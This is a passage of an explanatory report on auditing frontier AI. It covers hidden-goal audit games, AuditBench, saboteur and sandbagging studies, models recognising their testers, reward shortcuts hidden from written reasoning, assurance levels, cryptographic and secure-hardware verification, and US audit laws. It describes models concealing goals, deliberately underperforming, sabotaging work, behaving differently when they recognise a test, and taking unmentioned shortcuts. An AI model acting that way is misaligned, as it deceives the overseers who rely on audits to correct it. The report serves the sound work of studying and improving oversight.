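Useful evidence came from the training data, the model's internals and its behaviour. The training data described the invented biases, so a team could search it instead of relying on the model's answers. Researchers examined the internals with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label. Some features connected with the hidden goal were active even when the question was innocuous. The researchers also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had been trained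 to keep the goal secret only in its own replies, and the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the goal.

This result supports Casper and colleagues' argument that auditors need more than outputs, but it is weak statistical evidence. Even if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, it would be the outputs-only team one time in four. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more.

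Researchers who plant a goal in a model know what an audit should find, so they can measure how often audits succeed. When an audit of a commercial model finds nothing, nobody can check whether it missed something. In this experiment, all three teams with deeper access found the goal. But a method that works only 37 per cent of the time would still succeed in all three of three attempts about one time in 20, and all three teams examined the same model. The experiment included no model without a hidden goal, so it could not measure false alarms.

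### Automated auditors

People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time, so researchers can run them repeatedly to compare tools. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* tested an agent on the same model. Working alone, the agent found the goal in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Training-data search and interpretability tools were key to these successes. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often on a new problem.

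A second agent held many test conversations with models and found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the conversations it picked out.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provided a much larger set of test models. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They put each behaviour into four models, trained in different ways, and taught all 56 models not to admit to their planted behaviour. An investigating agent then examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

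The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts. That tool needed only the audited model's outputs, yet it did better than every tool that read or altered the model's internals.

This seems to contradict the March 2025 result, but the AuditBench agents had no training data to search. They also used their tools badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered one simple text-continuation tool, the agents never tried it. They ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger agent or a human expert might learn more from the audited models' internals.

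The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, so a tool that does well on one group may do little on another. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a discovery rate of about 83 to 91 per cent with a tool that pushes a model's internal activity towards honesty, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without it. But that study tested the tool only on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and such models are easier to audit. The best outputs-only tool in AuditBench had already reached 83 to 87 per cent on them.

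An earlier honesty tool in AuditBench cut the agent's success rate to 22.3 per cent. The tool often led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. An auditor therefore can't treat a model's confession as proof of a fault.

Allowing ten guesses makes all these figures look better than they should. An audit report that listed ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, would take a lot of work to follow up and be unfair to the developer. Every model in the set also had a planted behaviour, so an agent could accuse every model of something without lowering its score.

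### Adding innocent models

Researchers can measure false alarms only if they include models with nothing to find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model (*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and included two without this training. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor then had two hours to judge the five models.

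The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the probability of sabotage above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts on average. There were no false alarms, but with only two benign models, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 95 per cent confidence is still 78 per cent.

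The automated agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but left them out when it summarised thousands of conversations. The human auditor found them by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. The test was also easy, as the study's title indicates, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

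The UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations ran a harder game, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared two models that concealed their abilities by deliberately doing badly in tests, and three harmless models with odd habits that might arouse suspicion. After 160 person-hours, the auditing team had caught one of the two concealing models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless ones.

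The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. They found the concealing model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly. Retraining restored the full abilities of both concealing models, which would help a developer learn what a model can do. But it also raised the scores of some harmless models, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been concealing abilities. Taylor and colleagues caution that the study had too few models and only one auditing team, so it cannot give reliable detection rates.

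The gap between the two games' results does not show which auditors were better, because the games differed in too many ways. The saboteurs in one game made no attempt to hide, while in the other a team of experts was trying to defeat the auditors. A developer could report either detection rate as evidence about its own audits, so a reader would need to know how hard the test was.

### Planted and natural behaviour

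The detection rates so far all come from behaviour that researchers planted, and it isn't clear whether behaviour that arose naturally would be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues think their models may be too easy to audit. Training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves readable traces inside it, whereas a goal that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models may be too hard to audit, because a team designed them to fool auditors. A model that developed the same fault by accident might reveal it in its written reasoning.

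Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a method on both kinds. They trained a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but let the training change only a small share of the adjustable parameters. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should pick it up faster than one that has to learn it from scratch. The score is the strength of the behaviour after this limited training divided by its strength after training without the limit.

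In the first experiment, ten standard attempts to draw out planted behaviour produced the same results for models with and without it, but the limited training separated the two groups. The training also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. When the researchers changed 5 per cent of the parameters, the model scored 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two comparison behaviours, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs.

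With this method, an auditor needs to suspect the behaviour and be able to retrain the model, but doesn't need to know which situation triggers the behaviour. Other researchers had already discovered the false claims about code, so the experiment confirmed a known fault. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### When the model recognises the auditor

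An audit can also go wrong because of test recognition, which is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it, or who that person is, and to behave differently as a result. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an earlier study of 1,000 transcripts, in which leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations.

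In August 2026 the nonprofit AI lab Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, a study of how models respond to particular people. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks constant and varied only the user's stated identity. They used 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. The model saw the identity as it might in normal use, for example as an email address supplied by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

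Claude had four tasks, none of which depended on who was asking: predict its own behaviour in an ethical dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an answer, and respond to requests that might be harmful. With well-known AI figures, its confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary users. Its estimated chance of solving hard problems was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale.

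Differences this small would not change the outcome of most audits, but some individuals had much larger effects. Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more often when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. An auditor who measured how Claude handles such requests while logged in under a famous name could get a misleading figure. The auditor could check for this by repeating a sample of the tests under ordinary identities.

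The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Of these, 22 made less confident predictions for her, and the difference was statistically significant in 16 after correction for the number of tests. They had chosen her because her effect on Claude was among the largest, so these results do not describe a typical AI researcher. When they repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, she ranked only 45th out of 280, and other safety researchers had the largest effects.

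The study matters for auditing because the shifts in behaviour were hard to see. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30 per cent of its reasoning texts, and the older GLM-4.6 did so in 64 per cent. The latest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 per cent, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 per cent. The study did not find that models hide harmful behaviour from people they recognise.

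Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, does not think the field knows how to solve this problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, suggests observing models when they do not appear to recognise a test, which in practice might mean sampling real conversations. Steinhardt objects that random samples of ordinary use do not let auditors anticipate new problems. Sampling and deliberate testing can complement each other. Real conversations would show whether a model behaves as it did in the audit, but few would involve the rare and dangerous situations that auditors most want to test.

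### Written reasoning as evidence

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can be very informative when auditors are able to read it. In one conversation that Treutlein and colleagues published, a saboteur's reasoning openly mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. But the absence of such a statement proves much less. Anthropic reported in April 2025 that reasoning models do not always state their reasoning accurately. A model's answer can depend on something, such as the user's name, that never appears in the text. Auditors also sometimes see only part of the reasoning. For the Claude Sonnet models, Transluce could read only summaries.

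Training can also remove the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described a small training run, separate from the training of any released model. Google analysed this run to estimate how training directly on a model's written reasoning affects shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

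Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, language about shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them increased from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

An auditor who judged the model by its vocabulary would have concluded that the problem was shrinking when it was growing. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have missed about one in nine at the start of the run and more than one in three at the end. In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning during training, and shortcuts were still mentioned in it about as often as before. This suggests that training directly on the reasoning made those mentions less frequent.

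One small run does not show how common the problem is in released models, but it gives auditors a reason to ask whether the developer's training rewarded or penalised the reasoning text. They can find that out from training records and staff, but not from the text itself. They also need to compare the reasoning with what the model did. Anthropic is similarly cautious about whether a model recognises a test. For a set of case studies, it chose conversations in which the model had not mentioned being in a test, but it treats the lack of a mention as weak evidence that the model would behave the same way in real use.

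### What a clean result is worth

Marks told VentureBeat that if the best auditors look for a hidden goal and fail to find one, that will provide "some assurance". Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit, *d* the share of hidden goals that the audit detects, and *f* the share of innocent models that it wrongly accuses. Then

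P(hidden goal, given a clean result) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and that an audit detects 75 per cent of such goals and never raises a false alarm. The audit catches 75 of the 100 models and misses 25. The 900 models without a hidden goal all pass, so 925 models pass in total. A model that passes therefore has a 25/925, or about 2.7 per cent, chance of having a hidden goal, compared with 10 per cent before the audit.

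The next table shows the probability that remains after a clean result, for other starting probabilities and again assuming no false alarms. The first detection rate is the average for the hardest group of models in AuditBench, and the second is the result for its best tool.

| Share of hidden goals the audit detects | Probability before: 1% | Probability before: 10% | Probability before: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
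| 22.2% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 44% |
| 58.0% | 0.4% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 75% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 20% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.6% | 5% |

A weak audit barely changes the probability of a hidden goal, and two people who start from different estimates will still disagree after a good one. Nobody has a reliable figure for how many commercial models have hidden goals, so choosing a column requires judgement. The choice of row is also uncertain. Three of the four teams succeeded in 2025, but that 75 per cent success rate combines teams with very different access, and the only team limited to outputs found nothing.

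False alarms make an audit's flags much less reliable but have little effect on the reliability of a clean result. If the audit in the example also flagged 20 per cent of the models without hidden goals, 720 of them would pass instead of 900, and the probability that a passing model had a hidden goal would rise only from 2.7 to 3.4 per cent. But the audit would flag 180 models without hidden goals as well as the 75 with them, so only 29 per cent of its flags would be correct. A developer could reasonably ask for more evidence before withdrawing a model on that basis.

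An audit would detect fewer hidden goals if some models recognised that they were being tested. Suppose that half of the models with hidden goals recognise the audit and reveal nothing, while the audit catches 75 per cent of the others. It then detects only 37.5 per cent of hidden goals overall. If a model had a 10 per cent probability of having a hidden goal before the audit, a clean result lowers that to 6.5 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent if no models recognised the audit.

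A developer might respond by commissioning a second audit. If the second team also detects 75 per cent of hidden goals, and its mistakes are independent of the first team's, two clean results lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. But two teams that use the same tools on the same kinds of test are likely to miss the same things. If the second audit can't detect any of the goals that the first one missed, the probability stays at 2.7 per cent, where it was after the first audit.

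## A proposal for four levels of assurance

The value of a clean audit result depends on what the auditor could see and what they took on trust, and published accounts of AI audits often omit both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. It describes the first level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible.

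### Auditing the whole company

The paper defines frontier AI auditing as an independent third party verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to the developer's unpublished information. The proposal applies to developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best ones, and mainly to those that keep their model weights private. Several authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

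The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a system permanently deleting important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights
- "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

The paper compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list left out only incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. The paper's glossary includes biased outputs under unintended behaviour, but only when they are serious enough to risk large-scale harm. An audit could therefore leave out a modest disparity in one employer's hiring.

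Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more, but argue that public transparency alone cannot justify trust. Some details should stay confidential, others mean little without expert interpretation, and companies in other industries have a poor record of checking their own work.

They also argue that auditors should examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company's overall risk. They describe four ways this can happen. The auditor may examine the flagship product but not a riskier internal model. The company may change a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, as when a harmless chatbot becomes part of an agent that carries out long tasks. The public product may be secure while the servers that store the weights are not, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

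To avoid these errors, auditors would examine the company's models and systems, its computing hardware, and its governance, meaning who makes decisions and how. Examining governance would also help auditors decide how far to trust the documents they receive, because it can show who wrote them and under what pressures.

### From limited to very high assurance

A level 1 audit (limited assurance) examines one system over a few weeks or months. Auditors can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off its safety filters. They also interview key staff and receive a limited set of internal documents, but they take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between policies and documentation. In the paper's example, the auditors conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence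 that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. The paper acknowledges that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields.

At level 2 (moderate assurance), auditors spend months examining one or more systems and the company's wider practices. They see some of the models' internals, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company uses its computing power. They repeat some of the company's own tests and interview staff in several departments. Their conclusions rest mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, so they can detect carelessness and selective reporting of good results. They still assume that their samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and expected it to become achievable in early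 to mid-2026.

Level 3 (high assurance) audits last several years, and auditors may examine anything. They have full access to every model and to the training data, and they review major decisions as the company makes them. Continuous monitoring of computing use should reveal any large undisclosed training run. The auditors can detect most concealment if the monitoring equipment works and at least one of them is honest and competent.

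Level 4 (very high assurance) is for readers who believe the company would take any opportunity to cheat. Several independently selected teams inspect sites at short notice, take hardware samples apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The proposal borrows this standard from arms control and suggests that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. Even these auditors could miss a new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography.

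Suppose a developer claims, "This model passed our discrimination tests before release." An auditor might report the following at each level.

| Level | What the auditor could report | What readers must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's records show a pass. Our own three-week test found no gap between groups above the agreed limit. | The company ran its tests as described, on this model and before release |
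| 2 | We repeated a sample of the company's tests and got matching results. Release records show a pass before launch, and a statistical check suggests that the same model is now in use. | The tests we did not repeat were similar, and nobody falsified the records |
| 3 | We saw every test run, including failures, followed the release decision and have monitored the model since. | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
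| 4 | Tamper-evident records show that the model that passed is the one answering users, even if the company tried to deceive us. | Nobody has used an unknown method of evasion |

Moving from level 1 to level 2 makes a large difference to this claim, because a company can repeat a test until it gets the result it wants. A model that passes a noisy test one time in five has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An auditor who sees only the successful run would not know about the other attempts.

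### Is the audited model the one in use?

An audit helps users only if the company gives them the model that the auditor examined. In April 2025 Meta released one version of its Llama 4 Maverick model and entered a different one in LMArena, a public ranking in which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Meta's launch announcement credited the model's score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version", but LMArena later said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both quoted in Willison, 2025).

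LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the customised version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

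According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental". But Meta did not mention that the score did not apply to the model people could download.

LMArena could test the released model because Meta had published its weights. Outside auditors of a closed model typically see only the same interface as ordinary users, as *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switch to weaker or compressed models without notice when their servers are overloaded, so a substitution need not be a deliberate attempt to mislead the auditor.

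*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examined ways to detect a substitute model from outside. Methods that rely on the model's answers performed poorly at detecting a compressed version of the same model, and worse when the provider mixed in substitute answers at random. Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to words worked much better, but the auditor needs a trusted copy of the original. The paper found no software method that works reliably in all cases against a determined provider.

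*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. If a provider diverts one request in twenty, an auditor who sends 20 prompts has a 36 per cent chance of receiving no answers from the cheaper model (0.95²⁰). Honest providers also run the same model with different settings, so an auditor who compares the answers with a single reference copy may accuse an honest provider.

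### Proving a test result without revealing the model

Cryptography offers a way to tie a test result to a particular model while keeping the model secret. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, present a system called ZKAudit. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a reader that a calculation is correct while revealing nothing about its secret inputs beyond what the result gives away. An audit has five steps:

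1. The developer publishes commitments to its training data and to the model's weights. A commitment is a short string that works like a fingerprint. It fixes the contents without revealing them, so the developer cannot later swap in other weights.
2. The developer publishes a proof that training on the committed data produced the committed weights.
3. An auditor sends the developer a test in the form of a program, for example one that calculates selection rates for different groups.
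4. The developer runs the program privately and publishes the result with a second proof. This proof includes the fingerprint of the weights, which shows that the developer tested the committed model.
5. Anyone can check the proofs, each of which takes about 10 milliseconds.

To build a proof, the developer turns each step of the calculation into constraints that only a correct answer satisfies. For example, training involves a lot of rounded division. To prove that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number, the developer needs a remainder *r* that satisfies

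2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*, where 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*

For 17 divided by 5, the left side is 39. The correct answer, *b* = 3, gives *r* = 9, which is within the limit of 10. An answer of 4 would need *r* = −1, and an answer of 2 would need *r* = 19, so both fail. A neural network needs an enormous number of such steps, which makes proofs slow to produce even though they are quick to check.

ZKAudit worked on small image classifiers and a small film recommender. Proving one training step on a single image took up to 328 seconds. An audit of whether the recommender suppressed a particular film cost $0.42 or $10.59, depending on the precision required. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 because it required training the recommender twice to measure the effect of a change.

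A check of the demographic make-up of training data cost $108, but the researchers ran it on 1,020 flower photographs. The figure is therefore only a cost estimate, and the check did not test a model's decisions about people.

Proofs are much harder to produce for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B. At that rate, a discrimination test with 1,000 runs would take about four and a half days on one machine. The paper's method takes only milliseconds to commit to a run and prove it, but its proofs are about 3.4 MB instead of 183 kB, and each reveals the values along only one path through the network.

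*NanoZK* (2026) speeds up proving by handling each layer of a network separately, so that many processors can share the work. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the computation needed to prove the training of models with up to 13 billion parameters, but the estimate is based on timing individual operations on artificial data, not on training such a model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still describes the computing demands of these proofs as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

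Lenders may be able to use the method sooner. According to *ZK-SR117* (2026), a system called FairZK can prove that a model with tens of millions of parameters meets a group-fairness measure. It saves work by proving a combined statistic instead of each individual decision.

### Running the test in secure hardware

The main alternative is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. Phones use similar hardware to protect fingerprint data, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use it to run a test when the developer will not share its weights and the auditor will not share the questions:

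1. The sealed environment starts from published software. The chip signs a fingerprint of that software with a key that nobody can extract, so both sides can check what is running.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the sealed environment can decrypt them.
3. The environment runs the test and signs a statement that links the fingerprints of the model and the test to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
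4. When someone later uses the model, another sealed environment compares the weights with the logged fingerprint and refuses to run if they differ. The user receives each answer with a signed statement that it came from the audited model.

The fourth step would have exposed a switch like Meta's, provided that the released model also ran in such an environment.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, on ordinary processors rented from Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues report that the secure environment cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor without the secure mode. By their prices, it also cost about 48 times as much as a graphics processor (GPU), at $5.80 versus $0.12 per 100,000 tokens. They give the gap with the GPU as 21.7 times, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside the secure environment.

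Compression also changed the model. The compressed version answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version, though part of the gap came from a difference in context size. The hardware can certify that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two models treat groups in the same way as each other, so a developer that sells the full model would need to test that version.

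Secure GPUs could reduce the computing overhead and the need to compress the model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a secure GPU could run the uncompressed model, and that a production version could have an overhead as small as fivefold. When they wrote, secure GPUs could not work together on larger models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a secure mode that also encrypts the links between several GPUs. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried confidential evaluations on secure GPUs, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

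The parties must still trust the manufacturer of the secure hardware. In the prototype this was Amazon, which also rented out the machines. The parties could repeat the audit on several manufacturers' hardware and choose which signature to believe, but then a flaw in any of that hardware could leak the model. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (2026) warns that an attacker might replace the weights after the hardware has measured them. It proposes additional evidence that the computer carried out the certified operation and that nothing else influenced the output.

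*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties will trust only cryptography, and secure hardware where they are willing to trust its manufacturer.

### A correct result from the wrong test

Both methods can prove that a given program produced a given result on a given model, but not that the program was a good test of discrimination. The program might compare men with women and ignore age, or use questions that the model identifies as a test. The result may also not apply to the finished product if the developer adds instructions or filters that were not part of the test.

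Brundage and colleagues suggest that a public zero-knowledge certificate could replace an independent auditor. This is plausible for a narrow claim about a calculation, but someone independent would still need to choose the test. The certificate also cannot cover controls that depend on people, such as a manager's review.

### Why conclusions expire

Even a sound audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The company may rewrite the model's standing instructions, relax a filter or give the model access to a search engine, all without changing the weights. A hiring assistant that treated groups equally in the audit might stop doing so once it can look up candidates online.

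The paper's remedy is to attach conditions to every conclusion. The auditor states which model version, safety settings and form of deployment the conclusion covers, and what kind of change would require a new review. If such a change occurs, the conclusion automatically loses its status or receives a warning until someone has reviewed it. For the discrimination claim, the conditions might read:

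> This conclusion is valid for model version 3.1, with the instructions and filters in use on 1 March, for summarising job applications in English. It lapses after six months, or sooner if the company changes the weights, instructions or filters, or adds a tool or a language.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, by contrast, does not lapse just because the company replaces a model.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, carry out extra reviews after events such as a release or serious incident, and monitor the model's behaviour continuously and automatically.

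They acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. A sensitive trigger would cause false alarms. If an automated check runs every day and has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will wrongly suspend a conclusion three or four times a year. A less sensitive trigger might miss a gradual change in how the model treats a small group.

### Cost, secrecy and feasibility

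Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. They concede that some start-ups might abandon products because they could not afford even a low-level audit.

They propose matching the level of assurance to the risk and automating more of the work, although they expect that greater risks may justify spending the savings on more thorough checks. They also want most developers to take part, since careful companies would otherwise bear costs that their rivals avoid, which is one argument for laws that require audits.

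Companies may also object that auditors would learn their most valuable secrets, and that an auditor who works for several rivals could pass information between them. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already manage this risk during mergers, when small teams examine a competitor's confidential records but take no part in competitive decisions. Developers could divide the most sensitive material among several auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want the test environment to hide the auditors' questions from the company, so that it cannot train its models on them.

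The hardest problem at the top two levels is proving that the company has left nothing out. One approach is to compare the company's total computing capacity with the work it has declared. Suppose a data centre with 10,000 chips runs for 30 days, which gives 300,000 chip-days, and the company's records account for 291,000. The missing 3 per cent is too little to train a leading model from scratch, but more than enough to remove the safeguards from an existing one. An employee could also copy the weights onto a USB stick without affecting these figures. For such cases, the proposal relies partly on rewards for whistleblowers.

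They thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic for any audit that depends on zero-knowledge proofs, given the limited size of the models that recent proof systems can handle. Secure hardware is closer to practical use, but it covers only the computers that a company agrees to include. They also estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent safety evaluations of frontier AI, and proposed training academic researchers to help ease the shortage.

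## US audit requirements for frontier AI companies

The four levels of assurance are only a proposal, but on 6 July 2026 Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the first US law requiring the largest AI developers to undergo independent audits every year. California and Virginia instead passed laws about the auditors, and six companies have promised the White House that they will hire an auditor. None of these measures has yet required a company to complete an audit.

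### From disclosure to verification

Illinois built on a California law that relies on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom approved on 29 September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also protects whistleblowers, provides a channel for reporting safety incidents and includes a civil penalty (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

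California's SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that this is only the company's own statement of policy, and that neither California nor New York, which has a similar law, requires an audit. If a company skips a test that its framework promises, the state may not find out unless an employee reports it or an incident exposes it. Illinois will require an outside auditor to check whether companies follow their frameworks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a wider shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

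| Law | Signed | What it requires | Start or deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Large developers publish and follow a framework | 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million |
| Virginia HB 797 | 8 April 2026 | A legislative commission studies a framework for verifiers | Report due 1 November 2026 | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Large developers hire an independent auditor every year | 1 January 2028 for audits | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
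| California SB 813 | 9 September 2026 | A state agency sets criteria for verifiers | 1 January 2028 | Verifier can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | 9 September 2026 | AI auditors register with the state | 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register and referral for enforcement |

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A developer of such a model needs an audit if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Some duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that passes the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to comply with the audit rule.

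The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment must not depend on the result.

The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. It may forbid the auditor to copy or remove them, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct access to a model, so an auditor who wants either may have to negotiate for it. The Act also doesn't specify a level of assurance like those that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

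In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The assessment must cover whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. The PCAOB similarly asks whether people have the authority to operate a control. The auditor must also describe the methods used, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

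The audit covers only the section of the Act that deals with frameworks, transparency reports and related statements. A separate section requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An auditor must check that the framework covers how the company responds to incidents, but need not check whether the company met the 72-hour deadline.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's Attorney General and emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The auditor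 has no deadline.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which apply to a developer that has no audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, far below the 3 per cent or more that the EU AI Act allows. A company may therefore worry more about how customers and investors will react to an honest audit report than about the fine.

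### Rules for the auditors

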